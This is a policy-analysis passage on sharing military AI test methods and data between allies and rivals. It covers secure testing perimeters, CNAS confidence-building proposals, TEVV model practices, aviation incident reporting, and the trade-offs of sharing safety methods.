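A secure perimeter could be as useful for testing as for training. Ukraine could hold back some images, run a partner's model on them inside the perimeter, and report only the number of errors. The partner would not see the images, and Ukraine would not have to receive the weights in a usable form. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the general idea to an airport sniffer dog, which lets border agents check a suitcase without opening it, at a panel recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

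Such a system needs limits on how often people may use it. If a partner's model makes 20 errors on 1,000 images and 21 after the examiners add one more, the examiners know the new image fools the model. By repeating this, they could collect failure cases one at a time. The partner could also cheat by submitting hundreds of slightly different models and keeping the one with the best score, which would partly reflect luck. Allies can agree to a few tests a year on large sets of images, but each still has to trust whoever runs the computer.

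Ukraine has little reason to give every country such access. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage, and sharing it widely would weaken that leverage. Countries with nothing to offer in return may be left out, although some of them will buy weapons trained on the data.

### Proposals for sharing between rivals

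Rivals share much less, although they have some interests in common. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list possible confidence-building measures, which are actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended wars. They worry that each state may cut testing short because it fears that others will deploy first.

They suggest that leaders publicly stress the importance of testing, and that states promote common test standards and publish their test processes without technical details of any weapon. They also suggest joint civilian research on AI safety, modeled on Apollo–Soyuz, the 1975 American–Soviet space mission. They acknowledge that nobody could enforce common standards or verify that a state followed them. A state could also publish an excellent test procedure without following it.

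Their proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" partly avoids this difficulty. It builds on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps open a hotline. If the rule required a drone boat to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships, a warship's crew could measure the distance without seeing any code. Observers can check only outward acts this way, and could not tell by watching whether the boat would recognise a hospital ship in fog.

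Horowitz and Scharre concede that agreements of this kind can fail. The United States and China signed two, in 1998 and 2014, on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. The idea also remained at an early stage for some time. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. The charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a participant in the resulting workshop, who thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

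CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on over nearly two years. They met unofficially, so the text commits no government. Much of its technical advice matches the Pentagon's guidance to its own testers, such as testing in conditions as close as possible to real operations. The advice is less notable than the fact that Chinese and American experts agreed on it, and on two practices about disclosure.

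One recommendation in the fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, is that states "should publicly release aspects of their processes" for testing. It also recommends that, where national security allows, states consider publishing the criteria that determine how rigorously they test critical components, the criteria for judging how severe an accident could be, and their standards for legal reviews. All of these belong in the top rows of the table, but they would still be informative. If a state's published rule required 2,995 clean trials for any component that could cause a wrongful attack, other states could ask whether it had run that many, which they can't do with the Pentagon's standard of "sufficient" confidence because it sets no number.

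The other practice concerns "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. Governments and international agencies should consider standards for which incidents require an investigation, whether the investigation should stay within one country, who may see secret information about the system, and how much to disclose afterwards. The text does not answer these questions. The state that used the weapon would have the best access to its records but little credibility abroad, while foreign investigators would be more credible but probably see less.

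Brookings, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The talks carry little risk for governments because the participants cannot make commitments on their behalf, but this also limits what the talks can achieve.

### Confidential reporting in civil aviation

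Civil aviation shows how much an industry can learn from incidents when people are willing to report them. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

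Incident reporting to NASA works because of several conditions, most of which are absent between rival armed forces. NASA does not punish pilots or compete with airlines, so both can trust it with their reports. No organisation has that position between the American and Chinese navies, for example. Pilots also have legal protection when they report, whereas an officer who told a foreign body about a weapon's fault would probably be committing a crime.

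Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. Thousands of crews fly similar airliners, so a report without names could come from any of them. If only two navies operate drone boats of a certain size in the South China Sea, removing the navy's name from a report hides very little.

The greatest difference between reporting aviation hazards and reporting weapon faults is that hardly anyone wants to cause the accidents that pilots report. A pilot who warns that two runways look alike at night helps every other pilot, and a competing airline gains nothing by making the confusion worse. But a report that a munition confuses two vehicles at night would help an enemy exploit that confusion to avoid being hit.

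Most of these obstacles are much smaller within one country's forces or among close allies. An alliance could appoint a body that neither buys nor commands weapons, let it receive detailed reports in secret, and have it issue less detailed warnings. The body would still need to learn about near misses. In aviation, pilots notice them, but a munition that almost attacked a bus has nobody on board, so its operators would have to recover its records and examine the attacks it nearly made. Like accident records, these reports would not provide a failure rate.

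International rules for investigating airliner crashes come closer to the incident standards in the model practices. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the operator and manufacturer can send representatives. But states deliberately excluded military aircraft from these rules.

### Would sharing safety methods help an adversary?

Better testing makes weapons more effective as well as safer. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as the main drawback of their testing proposals, since a rival that learned to test well could field more reliable weapons. They suggest publishing only general descriptions of the testing process. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) also see the danger but argue that states have a moral duty to avoid pushing others into hasty deployment. Both pairs conclude that a state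 has to weigh the risk of a rival having better weapons against the risk of it having unsafe ones.

The case for sharing a test method depends heavily on whether accidents could start a larger war, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state sees a 5 per cent chance of war with its rival over ten years, and expects to lose 1,000 more lives in such a war if it shares the method. The expected loss is 50 lives. If sharing also cuts the chance of an accidental clash from 4 to 2 per cent, and a clash would kill 500 people, it saves an expected ten lives and is not worth it. If a clash would probably escalate and kill 10,000, sharing saves an expected 200 and is clearly worth it. Officials have no reliable way to estimate the real numbers.

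Whether sharing a test method speeds up a rival also depends on how the rival makes decisions. A rival that fields weapons only after they pass rigorous tests could field them sooner with better methods. Sharing a method would not speed up a rival that deploys weapons with little testing. That rival might not use the method either, in which case sharing would do the least good where untested weapons are the greatest danger. Horowitz and Scharre answer that public standards can strengthen the position of officials inside a government who want more testing. This seems plausible, but they offer no case in which it happened with a weapon.

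The reply that unsafe weapons endanger everyone is true only of some faults. If a rival's munition often fails to find tanks, most of the harm falls on the rival, whereas a munition that attacks airliners, neutral ships or a patrol in peacetime mostly harms others. A state can therefore share methods that mainly prevent faults that endanger others. Regan and Davidovic suggest sharing information on how to limit the area in which a system operates without supervision, and how to shut it down safely if it leaves that area.

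At the 2021 panel, Toner offered a Cold War precedent for sharing. She said the United States developed locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, then gave the technology to the Soviet Union because both sides were safer if Soviet weapons had the locks too. She cited no source, and the history may be less simple. Her reasoning holds for locks because they do not make a warhead more accurate. A monitor that keeps a drone out of a neighbour's airspace is similar. Sharing methods for testing target recognition is harder to justify, because a rival that used them to stop its munition from attacking buses would probably also enable it to find more troop carriers.
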